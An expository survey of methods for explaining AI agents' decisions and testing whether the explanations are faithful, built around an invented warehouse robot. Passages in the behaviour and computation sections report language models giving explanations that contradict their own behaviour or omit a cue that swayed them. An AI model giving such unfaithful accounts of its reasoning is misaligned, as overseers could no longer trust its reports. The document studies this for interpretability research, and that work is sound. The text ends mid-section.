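# Explaining the decisions of AI agents and groups of agents, and whether the explanations are faithful

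## Agent decisions, explanations and what faithfulness means

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Some agents steer robots or play games; others search the web and run code for a user. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain to people why such systems do what they do. Many of its methods produce post-hoc explanations, which are generated after the decision by a process other than the one that made it, so they are not guaranteed to be right. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually produced the decision. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so researchers use indirect measures of faithfulness that rest on different assumptions.

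### A robot at a crossing

In this invented example, a robot carrying a late parcel through a warehouse stops at a crossing and waits. Another robot is nearby, and a line is painted across the floor in front of the crossing. A supervisor asks why the first robot is waiting.

A robot that stops at a crossing may be stopping for a painted line, although most people would say it is letting another robot pass. Suppose that during training every busy crossing had a painted line and no quiet crossing did. A controller that stops for lines would then have behaved exactly like one that stops for robots, so a supervisor who sees the robot stop cannot tell which controller it has.

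### States, actions and values

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A state is the information that describes the situation, which here means where the robots are, how late the parcel is and what marks are on the floor. If the agent receives only part of the state, that part is called an observation. An action is something the agent can do, such as wait or go. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. The action value, written Q(s,a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

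For the best possible policy, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, write the action value as

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s,a,s′) [R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here T is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′, and R is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each one.

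Suppose that, at the crossing, a delivery has a reward of 10, a collision has a reward of −40 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. If the robot goes now, it has a 90% chance of delivering and a 10% chance of colliding, so going is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If it waits one step, it earns nothing yet, but the crossing will then be clear and the delivery certain, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot should therefore wait, even though the parcel is late. A neural network only estimates these values from the robot's sensor readings, and its estimate of 9 for waiting can be based on the painted line as easily as on the other robot.

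In a language-model agent, by contrast, a large language model receives a text with the goal and the events so far and writes more text, some of which is a command to a tool such as a search engine. The agent adds the tool's output to the text and repeats the cycle. It usually has no list of action values to look up. The warehouse robot could use either a trained network that turns camera images into "wait" or "go", or a language model that queries a traffic system and issues movement commands.

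Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that explanations of tool-using agents should cover the whole trajectory of states, actions and observations, because errors build up over many steps. They tested this on two benchmarks. Attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output, could identify the kinds of behaviour associated with success overall, but could not reliably find the rule an agent had broken in a particular failed run. Checking the run's log against a list of rules could. These checks showed that agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs. That figure depends on the judgement of the language model that did the checking, which was not told which runs had failed.

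### What people ask

| Question | At the crossing | What the answer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Why did the robot wait? | The conditions that led to waiting |
| Why not? | Why didn't it go, with the parcel late? | The difference that tipped the choice |
| What if? | What would it have done with no other robot near? | The choice in a changed situation |
| When? | When does it wait at crossings? | The range of situations that lead to waiting |
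| What next? | What will it do once the other robot has passed? | A plan, or a forecast of the next action |

Similar lists appear across the field. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built a bank of such questions in *Questioning the AI* and used it in interviews with 20 design practitioners. The bank also includes "how to be that" (what would have to change for the robot to go?) and "how to still be this" (what could change and still leave the robot waiting?). Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) included both types in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, a checklist for assessing how well a system can explain itself.

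Why-questions are less dominant than the research literature would suggest. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% were why-questions, while 21.4% were about plain details of what the robot had done. Participants gave why-questions the second-lowest average importance and gave the highest to questions about hypothetical difficulties and about how the robot makes sure it acts correctly. However, the videos came from public robot demonstrations, where little goes wrong, and a supervisor dealing with a late parcel has more reason to ask why.

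A why-question usually implies a comparison. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) draws on work in philosophy and psychology which holds that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that a good answer cites a cause present in one case and absent from the other. Oxygen does not explain why one barn burned and others did not, because they all had oxygen. "Why did it wait rather than go?" calls for an answer about the risk of collision, while "Why did it wait here, when it drove straight over the last crossing?" may call for one about the painted line. In the household study, only 28% of the why-questions stated the alternative, so whoever answers the others has to guess it.

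Questions also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation describes how the agent behaves in general. A global explanation can be a set of rules or a selection of demonstrations. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) builds on the use of demonstrations. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of the field and counted 192 papers on explaining whole policies, 105 on single actions and 11 on single runs.

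They argue that recurring habits, which fall between the single action and the whole policy, also need explaining. Their example is a music service that plays the same song in response to a tenth of all requests. The song is fine, so no single play needs explaining, but the pattern does. They define a behaviour as any function that takes a policy and returns a number for how strongly the policy shows the habit. For the warehouse robot, that number could be its average probability of waiting at a fixed set of crossings with a painted line and no traffic. A high value would show that the robot tends to wait at such crossings, which the supervisor could not learn from a single stop.

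### Faithful, plausible and useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the system's actual reasoning. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A third property, usefulness, is whether the explanation helps someone do their job, and an explanation can have any one of the three without the other two.

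An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a supervisor is told that a robot stopped to wait for another robot, and believes it, but the robot's network makes it stop at painted lines. The supervisor reroutes the other robots, but the parcels are still late because the robot still stops at the lines.

An explanation can be faithful without being convincing or useful. If an engineer printed every multiplication the network performed in reaching "wait", the printout would be exact, but it would convince nobody and the supervisor could do nothing with it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations from real methods can also track the decision process closely and still be too technical to act on.

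An explanation can be useful without being faithful or plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a text classifier that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. These highlights still help because some look more plausible than others. If the classifier instead highlighted random commas when it was right and random full stops when it was wrong, both displays would look like nonsense, but a user who had learned the code would still know when to overrule the classifier.

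Jacovi and Goldberg state two rules for testing that follow from this. People's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Better performance by users cannot measure it either, as the classifier shows. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs, instead of whether it is faithful, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere.

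### Matching behaviour in other situations

The literature contains three different standards for what a faithful explanation must match. Under the behaviour standard, an explanation is faithful if it fits what the agent does in other situations. If the robot waited because of the other robot, it should go when the other robot is absent, whether or not there is a line. A changed situation of this kind is called a counterfactual.

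The usual test is simulatability, which measures how well an observer who has the explanation can predict what the agent does. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed an early version in 2017, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used edited inputs, so that the observer has to apply the explanation to a new case. For reinforcement-learning agents, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes versions in which people predict the agent's next action, its final goal, or its goal for the next few steps. These tests don't break the rule against human opinion, because observers don't rate the explanation and their predictions are checked against the agent's own behaviour.

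A high score alone proves little, because an observer might have guessed without the explanation that robots wait at busy crossings. Newer designs therefore measure how much the explanation improves the prediction. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees the original case, the model's answer and the new case, and makes a prediction, then predicts again with the explanation added. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the same comparison and scale the gain by how much room for improvement there was.

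An explanation may not apply to every new case. One about other robots, for example, doesn't help predict what the robot does with a flat battery. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore counts only the cases for which the explanation implies an answer, and measures how often that predicted answer matches the model's real one.

Mayne and colleagues describe a clear example of an unfaithful explanation. They gave the language model GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, although its explanation implied that it would drive on again.

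### Matching the record

Under the record standard, an explanation is faithful if it fits the execution trace, the log of the agent's actions, its tool calls and the results it got back. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) require every positive statement in an explanation to point to a log entry, and they leave open anything without one. Checking against the log can show that an agent acted as though it had established something when the log contains no evidence for it. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model that answers questions about a robot without access to the robot's logs may make the answers up.

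An explanation can predict an agent's behaviour well and still give the wrong reason for a particular decision. Suppose the rule "it waits when another robot is within two metres" predicts 99 out of 100 of a robot's stops. For one stop, however, the log shows that the traffic server sent a halt command before the other robot came into range. The rule gives a false account of that stop, even though it is still a good guide to how the robot behaves.

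### Matching the computation

Under the computation standard, an explanation is faithful if it fits the process inside the agent that produced the action. A log is not enough to establish this. Suppose there was no halt command, and a robot's log has three entries: robot detected, line detected, wait. "It stopped after detecting the other robot" and "It stopped after detecting the line" are both consistent with the log. Vineis and colleagues accept this limit, and their method covers only recorded behaviour and evidence.

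Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows the same gap in language models. He tested four models on multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. The sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked afterwards for their reasons, three of the four models credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The transcripts are enough to show that the explanations left out a real cause, but not whether the computation that wrote them used the expert's sentence without mentioning it or never used it at all.

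More behavioural testing is good at ruling out explanations. For example, the supervisor can paint a line at an empty crossing, and if the robot drives straight over it, the line alone is not enough to stop the robot. But inferring the mechanism from the behaviour requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They found that many evaluation methods rely on this assumption, but did not endorse it.

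*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reason to reject it. The researchers trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer in each network. To test a group, they replaced its values with values from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The researchers also built two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs match exactly at a chosen delay. Input-output trials at that delay can't tell the two apart, however many are run, but recording one internal unit identifies the network at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

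Examining a network's internals does not always single out one explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exactly one of these two inputs is true" and tried every candidate explanation of how it did so. Several incompatible explanations passed the field's standard tests perfectly. By contrast, He and colleagues could certify 220 of 223 claims about the internals of language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The results are compatible because the claims that He and colleagues tested were narrower. A claim such as "some group of two components carries the answer" can be true of several groups at once, and it is consistent with more than one account of the algorithm. In the warehouse, an engineer might establish that a particular group of units carries the painted line's influence on the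 decision to wait, and still have several accounts of how the network uses the line to reach that decision.

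## Explanations read from the agent's own values and goals

Designers can build an agent so that people can read some of the numbers or rules that decide its actions. An engineer can then learn something about how the agent reached a decision without examining the internal units of a network. Some of these agents keep a separate action value for each kind of reward, and others follow goals and rules that a programmer wrote.

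### A separate value for each kind of reward

An ordinary action value is a single number. If a warehouse robot's network gives waiting a value of 3 and going a value of 0, the robot waits, but the numbers don't show whether collisions or energy use tipped the choice. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use a method that keeps these considerations apart. The designer first sorts the rewards into kinds, such as delivery, collision and energy. Each kind c has its own reward function, and the total reward is their sum:

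R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a)

The agent then learns a separate action value Q_c(s,a) for each kind, which estimates the future reward of that kind alone. To choose an action, it adds up these components and takes the action with the highest total:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

To explain why the agent took action a₁ and not a₂, the method subtracts one action's components from the other's:

Δ_c(s,a₁,a₂) = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

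A positive difference is a reason for a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. The values below are for a busier crossing than the one in the earlier example, so even waiting carries some risk.

| | Delivery | Collision | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Go | 9 | −7 | −2 | 0 |
| Difference | −4 | +6 | +1 | +3 |

Waiting gives up 4 points of expected delivery reward, but it saves 6 points in collisions and 1 in energy.

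A supervisor can easily read three differences, but some agents have many more. The reward function for one agent that plays the video game Dota 2 adds up over ten kinds of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to account for the choice. Let d be the total size of the negative differences, which is 4 here. The first part of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set M of positive differences that outweighs d:

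MSX⁺ = the smallest M for which Σ Δ_c > d, summing over c in M

The algorithm finds this set by adding the positive differences, largest first, until their sum exceeds d. At the crossing, d is 4 and the collision difference is 6, so the collision component is enough by itself. The explanation leaves out energy, although energy also favours waiting.

The second part, MSX⁻, shows why every reason in the first part is necessary. Let v be the sum of the differences in MSX⁺, excluding the smallest. MSX⁻ is then the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is greater than v. At the crossing, the collision component is the only difference in MSX⁺, so v = 0 and the delivery loss of 4 is enough. The full explanation is that avoiding a collision outweighs a slower delivery.

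If the collision difference were 3.5, it would no longer outweigh the delivery loss of 4, so MSX⁺ would also have to include energy, for a total of 4.5. Both reasons are necessary because leaving energy out would give v = 3.5, which is less than 4. If waiting were better on every component, both sets would be empty.

### How the agent learns the components

A component value is a forecast, and it is accurate only if it is based on the right future behaviour. After each step, the agent updates it using the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Calculating that discounted value requires an assumption about what the agent will do next.

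An earlier method called the hybrid reward architecture, or HRA, moves each component towards

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′,a′)

Every component therefore assumes that the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that component alone. The delivery value assumes a robot that always hurries and the collision value assumes one that is always careful, but no single robot behaves in both ways. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the next action a⁺ with the highest total value, and use it for every component:

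r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺)

The researchers proved that this rule reaches the correct component values for the best policy when the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in a small grid world where they could calculate the true values, the network version had almost no error, while HRA had large errors.

The HRA agent also behaved strangely there. Standing directly below a treasure, it walked into a wall until the run ended. Its component values showed why: taking the treasure would have ended the run, and the gold component predicted that the agent would collect gold elsewhere first, which it never did.

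A third rule, SARSA, learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including its random exploratory actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) used SARSA to train an agent for a simple strategy game. The trained agent appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. But its values predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units, even for many attacks on enemies, because it had attacked friendly units at random during training.

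Component values also help designers find faults in an agent's design. When Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, they found that shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, controlled nearly all its decisions. Near the landing pad, speed and distance from the pad explained why the agent fired its main engine, and the crash penalty hardly mattered. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic agents, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The values in these agents guide the training of the network that chooses, so their sum does not directly determine the action.

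### Choosing which moments to show

Reward decomposition explains one choice at a time, but an agent may make thousands. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used action values to select a few moments for people to watch. They score the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The busy crossing scores 3 − 0 = 3. An empty aisle, where a short wait makes very little difference, might score 0.1. The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, keeps the highest-scoring states and cuts a short clip around each one. For Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five 40-step clips. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, which makes the clips less repetitive.

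Forty people watched summaries of pairs of Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time, and chose which agent should play for them. Their odds of choosing the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS summaries as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds for the hardest pair were 4.2 times as high with the more varied summaries as with basic HIGHLIGHTS. People's confidence did not rise with their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips only for the pair of medium difficulty, and people were no more confident about that pair. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short summary has left out.

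HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard comparison, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in a user study. Its summaries show viewers how the agent behaves in situations where the values it assigns to different actions vary widely. If a badly trained robot gives "wait" and "go" similar values when a person steps into its path, the summary may leave that moment out. Viewers also can't tell how often a situation occurs.

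The formula can select uninformative moments. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that in a small version of Pac-Man, the formula favoured positions right next to food, where eating and turning away have very different values. People can learn little from those positions about how the agent finds its way to food. The worst action may also be one that the agent would never consider. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) therefore used the gap between the best and second-best actions in Pac-Man, where several of the nine possible moves were redundant.

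The clips also don't show why an agent acted. For example, a clip of the warehouse robot waiting at a busy crossing doesn't show whether it stopped because of the painted line or the other robot.

### Goals and rules written by a programmer

A belief-desire-intention agent follows goals and plans that a programmer has written. Its beliefs are what it currently takes to be true, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Each plan has conditions that must hold before the agent can use it. An explanation can therefore list the goals and conditions that led to an action.

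Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, represents these plans as a tree, in which each goal branches into steps to complete or options to choose between. In one example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better free coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts:

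- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is "Why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?", most of this is irrelevant. Winikoff's algorithm removes the goals that both actions serve, the conditions for earlier actions, and any choices made before the two options separated in the tree. The remaining explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. When the question names no alternative, the algorithm combines the answers for all the alternatives the tree allows.

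Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

Winikoff then ran an online study with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three written scenarios. Participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042).

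Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust. The systems in the scenarios behaved sensibly, so the study could not show whether contrastive explanations help people notice mistakes.

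When participants later compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the last two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, a drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it did this "instead of charging the battery because I was not at the charging station". That leaves out the low battery, which is probably what most people would want to know about. Winikoff attributes a similar result with the pancake robot to the algorithm assuming an alternative that participants did not have in mind. He recommends letting users state the alternative themselves.

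### Faithful by construction

Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition is faithful because the component values are part of the agent. They contrast it with saliency maps, which researchers usually compute after training to highlight the parts of an input that most affected an output. A similar argument applies to goals and rules programmed into an agent.

The argument is correct about the last step of the decision. At the crossing, the collision difference of +6 was part of the sum, and without it the total would have favoured going, by 3 points. In a belief-desire-intention agent, the listed conditions did make the plan available. Neither explanation depends on a separate model's estimate of the reason.

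The component values can still be wrong about the rewards the agent will later receive. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, whose components Juozapaitis and colleagues had found misleading. The agents still chose each action using the sum of those components, so the explanation was accurate about how the agent compared actions, but not necessarily about the rewards its actual behaviour would bring.

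More seriously, the values don't show which features of the scene produced them. If the collision value of −7 came from the painted line, the explanation would still be that the robot waited to avoid a collision, and a supervisor would assume that it had detected the other robot. Rerunning the robot with the scene changed could expose the mistake.

Rules have the same gap whenever a belief comes from a sensor. Suppose a programmer writes "wait if another robot is near", and a camera network detects a nearby robot whenever it sees a painted line. The explanation "I waited because another robot was near" accurately describes the rule and the belief, but the belief is false and the explanation omits its source.

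Errors can also arise when someone puts an explanation into words. In Winikoff's study, software selected the reasons and a person wrote them in English. In two drone scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the published full explanations cite a task to guide a rescuer. This mismatch may partly explain why people who read full explanations trusted the drone less.

Action values also don't show which future the agent expects, because different futures can have the same value. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) addresses this by having the agent learn a map of the states it expects to visit after each action. In a taxi task, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different, equally good plans. For agents that use neural networks, the maps are only approximate.

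van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, simulate the agent's policy and an alternative suggested by the user, then report how the outcomes differ. In a pilot survey, 82 people tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action. The simulation needs a model of how the environment responds to actions. If the agent has to learn that model separately, any errors in it will carry over into the explanation.

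### User studies of reward decomposition

Anderson and colleagues tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play the strategy game and saw bars showing the agent's component values, saliency maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's move before seeing the explanation for it. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

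People who saw the bars gave better descriptions than people who did not (p = 0.012). But in comparisons between individual groups, only the group with both bars and maps did significantly better than the group with neither. The eight participants who noticed the agent's exaggerated fear of damaging friendly units had all seen the bars.

The explanations did not consistently improve predictions. At three decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate, apparently because some people tried to use too much information. At another decision, everyone who saw only the bars predicted wrongly. The agent's own health was important to that choice, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the saliency maps to see this. This is consistent with the warehouse example, where the values show what the agent is trading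 off but not what it is responding to.

Septon and colleagues ran two studies, with 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants had to work out which rewards each agent put first, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. The bars improved their answers in both games, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man. Combining the two was not significantly better overall than using the bars with randomly chosen moments. For one driving agent with similar rewards for speed and lane changes, participants were right 55% of the time with the combination and 44% with the bars on random moments, but the margins of error overlapped. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, since the bars display almost exactly what participants had to work out.

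*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a related explanation that lists the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps. The study asked 100 people to identify which of four goals a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. With this explanation, people were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the gain came from an agent trained to lose a life quickly, whose goal people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could have identified its goal from the minus signs alone. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. People were right more often, 53.0% of the time, when they saw videos of the agent in similar situations.

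## Explanations from a simpler model fitted to the agent

Most trained agents have no separate reward components or written goals for people to read. Researchers can instead train a surrogate model, a simpler model that copies the agent's choices, and take the explanation from the copy. Saulières counted 34 works that explain a whole policy this way, half using decision trees and nine using graphs.

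### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in an action. A tree for the warehouse robot might first test whether another robot is within two metres. If so, the action is "wait". If not, the tree might then test whether the battery is low. To build the tree, an engineer runs the agent, records each state with the action the agent chose, and gives the records to a standard fitting algorithm. The algorithm finds the test that best separates the actions, then repeats this within each branch.

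A tree built only from these records can fail once it controls the robot. If it brakes slightly late at a crossing, the robot is then in a position that the original agent never reached. The records contain no example of what to do there, so the tree's next choice may be worse. The DAgger algorithm, short for dataset aggregation, addresses this by letting the tree control the robot and recording the states the robot reaches. For each state, it finds the action the original agent would have taken and adds it to the data. It then fits a new tree and repeats the process.

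DAgger counts every mistake equally, although some cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

Here V(s) is the expected future reward if the original agent continues from state s, and the second term is the value of the worst available action. If the agent always takes its highest-valued action, this weight equals the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. The busy crossing has a weight of 3 and the empty aisle 0.1, so when VIPER fits the next tree, it is 30 times as likely to pick a given record of the crossing as a given record of the aisle.

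The weighting produces much smaller trees. In the video game Pong, VIPER's tree achieved a perfect score with 769 nodes, while DAgger's needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even VIPER's trees are larger than necessary to perform as well as they do.

To explain one decision, the engineer follows the tree from the first test to the action and lists the tests along the way. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated rescue robot that can clear rubble, and used a language model to put the path into prose. The paper compared a robot that explores every room first with one that clears rubble as soon as it finds it. In one state both robots moved east, but the first robot's path consisted mostly of tests for unexplored rooms and the second's mostly of tests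 for rubble. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) described such a path as rules the agent "may have reasoned with", because the tree only approximates the agent.

### Grouping states into a graph

A path through a tree explains one choice but doesn't show what the agent will do next. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) addresses this with abstract policy graphs. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow shows the probability that the agent's action leads to another group.

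The algorithm first sorts the recorded states by the action the agent takes. Within each group, it then measures how much each yes-or-no feature matters to the expected future reward:

I = (V₀ − V₁) √(p₀p₁)

V₀ and p₀ are the average value of the states without the feature and their share of the group, and V₁ and p₁ are the same quantities for the states with the feature. Suppose the parcel is late in half of the states where the robot waits, and the average value is 9 when it is on time and 3 when it is late. The importance of lateness is then 6 × √0.25 = 3. The algorithm splits groups on the most important feature, ignoring the sign, until no feature's importance exceeds a chosen threshold. It then counts transitions between groups to find their probabilities. If 70 of 100 recorded moves from one group lead to a second group, the arrow from the first to the second gets a probability of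 0.7.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on an artificial manufacturing task in which some parts require other parts. With records from only 10% of the states, it correctly identified whether a feature mattered in a given state more than 93% of the time. The graphs also stayed small as the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion. But they calculated the policies and values exactly, so the results don't show how well the method works when a neural network's errors affect them. When actions had partly random outcomes, the graphs' predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went.

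A related method estimates action and transition probabilities without assuming anything about how the agent works internally. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) develops this method further, and researchers have also extended it to teams of agents.

### The shortest rule for an action

A supervisor who asks when a robot waits wants a rule that covers many states. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, describe each state by yes-or-no features that people understand. They then use Quine-McCluskey, a standard algorithm for simplifying logical expressions, to look for the shortest logical rule that separates the states where the robot takes an action from those where it doesn't. They applied their system to hand-written controllers and ones trained by reinforcement learning.

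Three features describe each situation: whether another robot is near, whether there is a painted line, and whether the parcel is late. Three digits record them in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so 110 means that another robot is near and there is a line, but the parcel is on time. Suppose the log covers all eight combinations, and the robot waits in 111, 110, 101 and 100.

1. The algorithm merges situations that differ in one digit. For example, 111 and 110 become 11–, where the dash means that lateness makes no difference, and 101 and 100 become 10–.
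2. It merges the results in the same way, so 11– and 10– become 1––.
3. No further merging is possible. The pattern 1–– covers every wait and nothing else, so the rule is "wait when another robot is near".

In the actual warehouse, however, the other robot and the line always appear together, so the log contains only four combinations: the robot waits in 111 and 110, and goes in 001 and 000. If the algorithm may treat the missing combinations either way, it finds two equally short rules, 1–– for the other robot and –1– for the line. If it assumes that the robot goes in every missing combination, it finds 11–, which requires both. All three rules fit the log perfectly, but they make different predictions about situations outside it:

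| Rule for waiting | Robot near, no line | Line, no robot near |
|---|---|---|
| Another robot is near | Wait | Go |
| There is a line | Go | Wait |
| Both | Go | Go |

The method also needs a short list of features, because each extra feature doubles the number of possible combinations. With 20 features, there are more than a million.

### Causal graphs of what actions achieve

People may also want to know what an action was for. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain this using a graph of how actions lead to rewards. A person draws the graph, showing which quantities affect which others and which action is responsible for each effect. While the agent trains, the method uses its experience to estimate the size of each effect. To answer a why-question, the method follows the graph from the action to the reward and reports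 the first and last links in the chain.

The main example is an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game about building armies. The agent built a supply depot, and the question was why it didn't build barracks instead. The agent had one depot, and the model calculated that it would build barracks if it had three. So the explanation was that the agent needed more supply depots to reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

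Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing, and those in the explanation groups could ask why it did or didn't take an action. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

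| Explanation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| List of relevant quantities | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People made significantly better predictions with the simpler causal explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with the list of relevant quantities (p = 0.034). The more detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.097). None of the explanations had a significant effect on trust.

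The explanations helped people in the study predict the agent, but the graph describes how the game works, not how the network chooses. An agent that had only learned to repeat a fixed opening could receive the same explanation about needing more depots. Madumal and colleagues also used the fitted equations to predict the agent's actions directly. With the simplest type of equation, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 68.4% in a spacecraft landing task.

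### How closely a copy matches

The usual measure of a copy is its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the agent. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write it as

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[copy(s) = agent(s)]

The bracket counts 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't, and |S| is the number of states tested.

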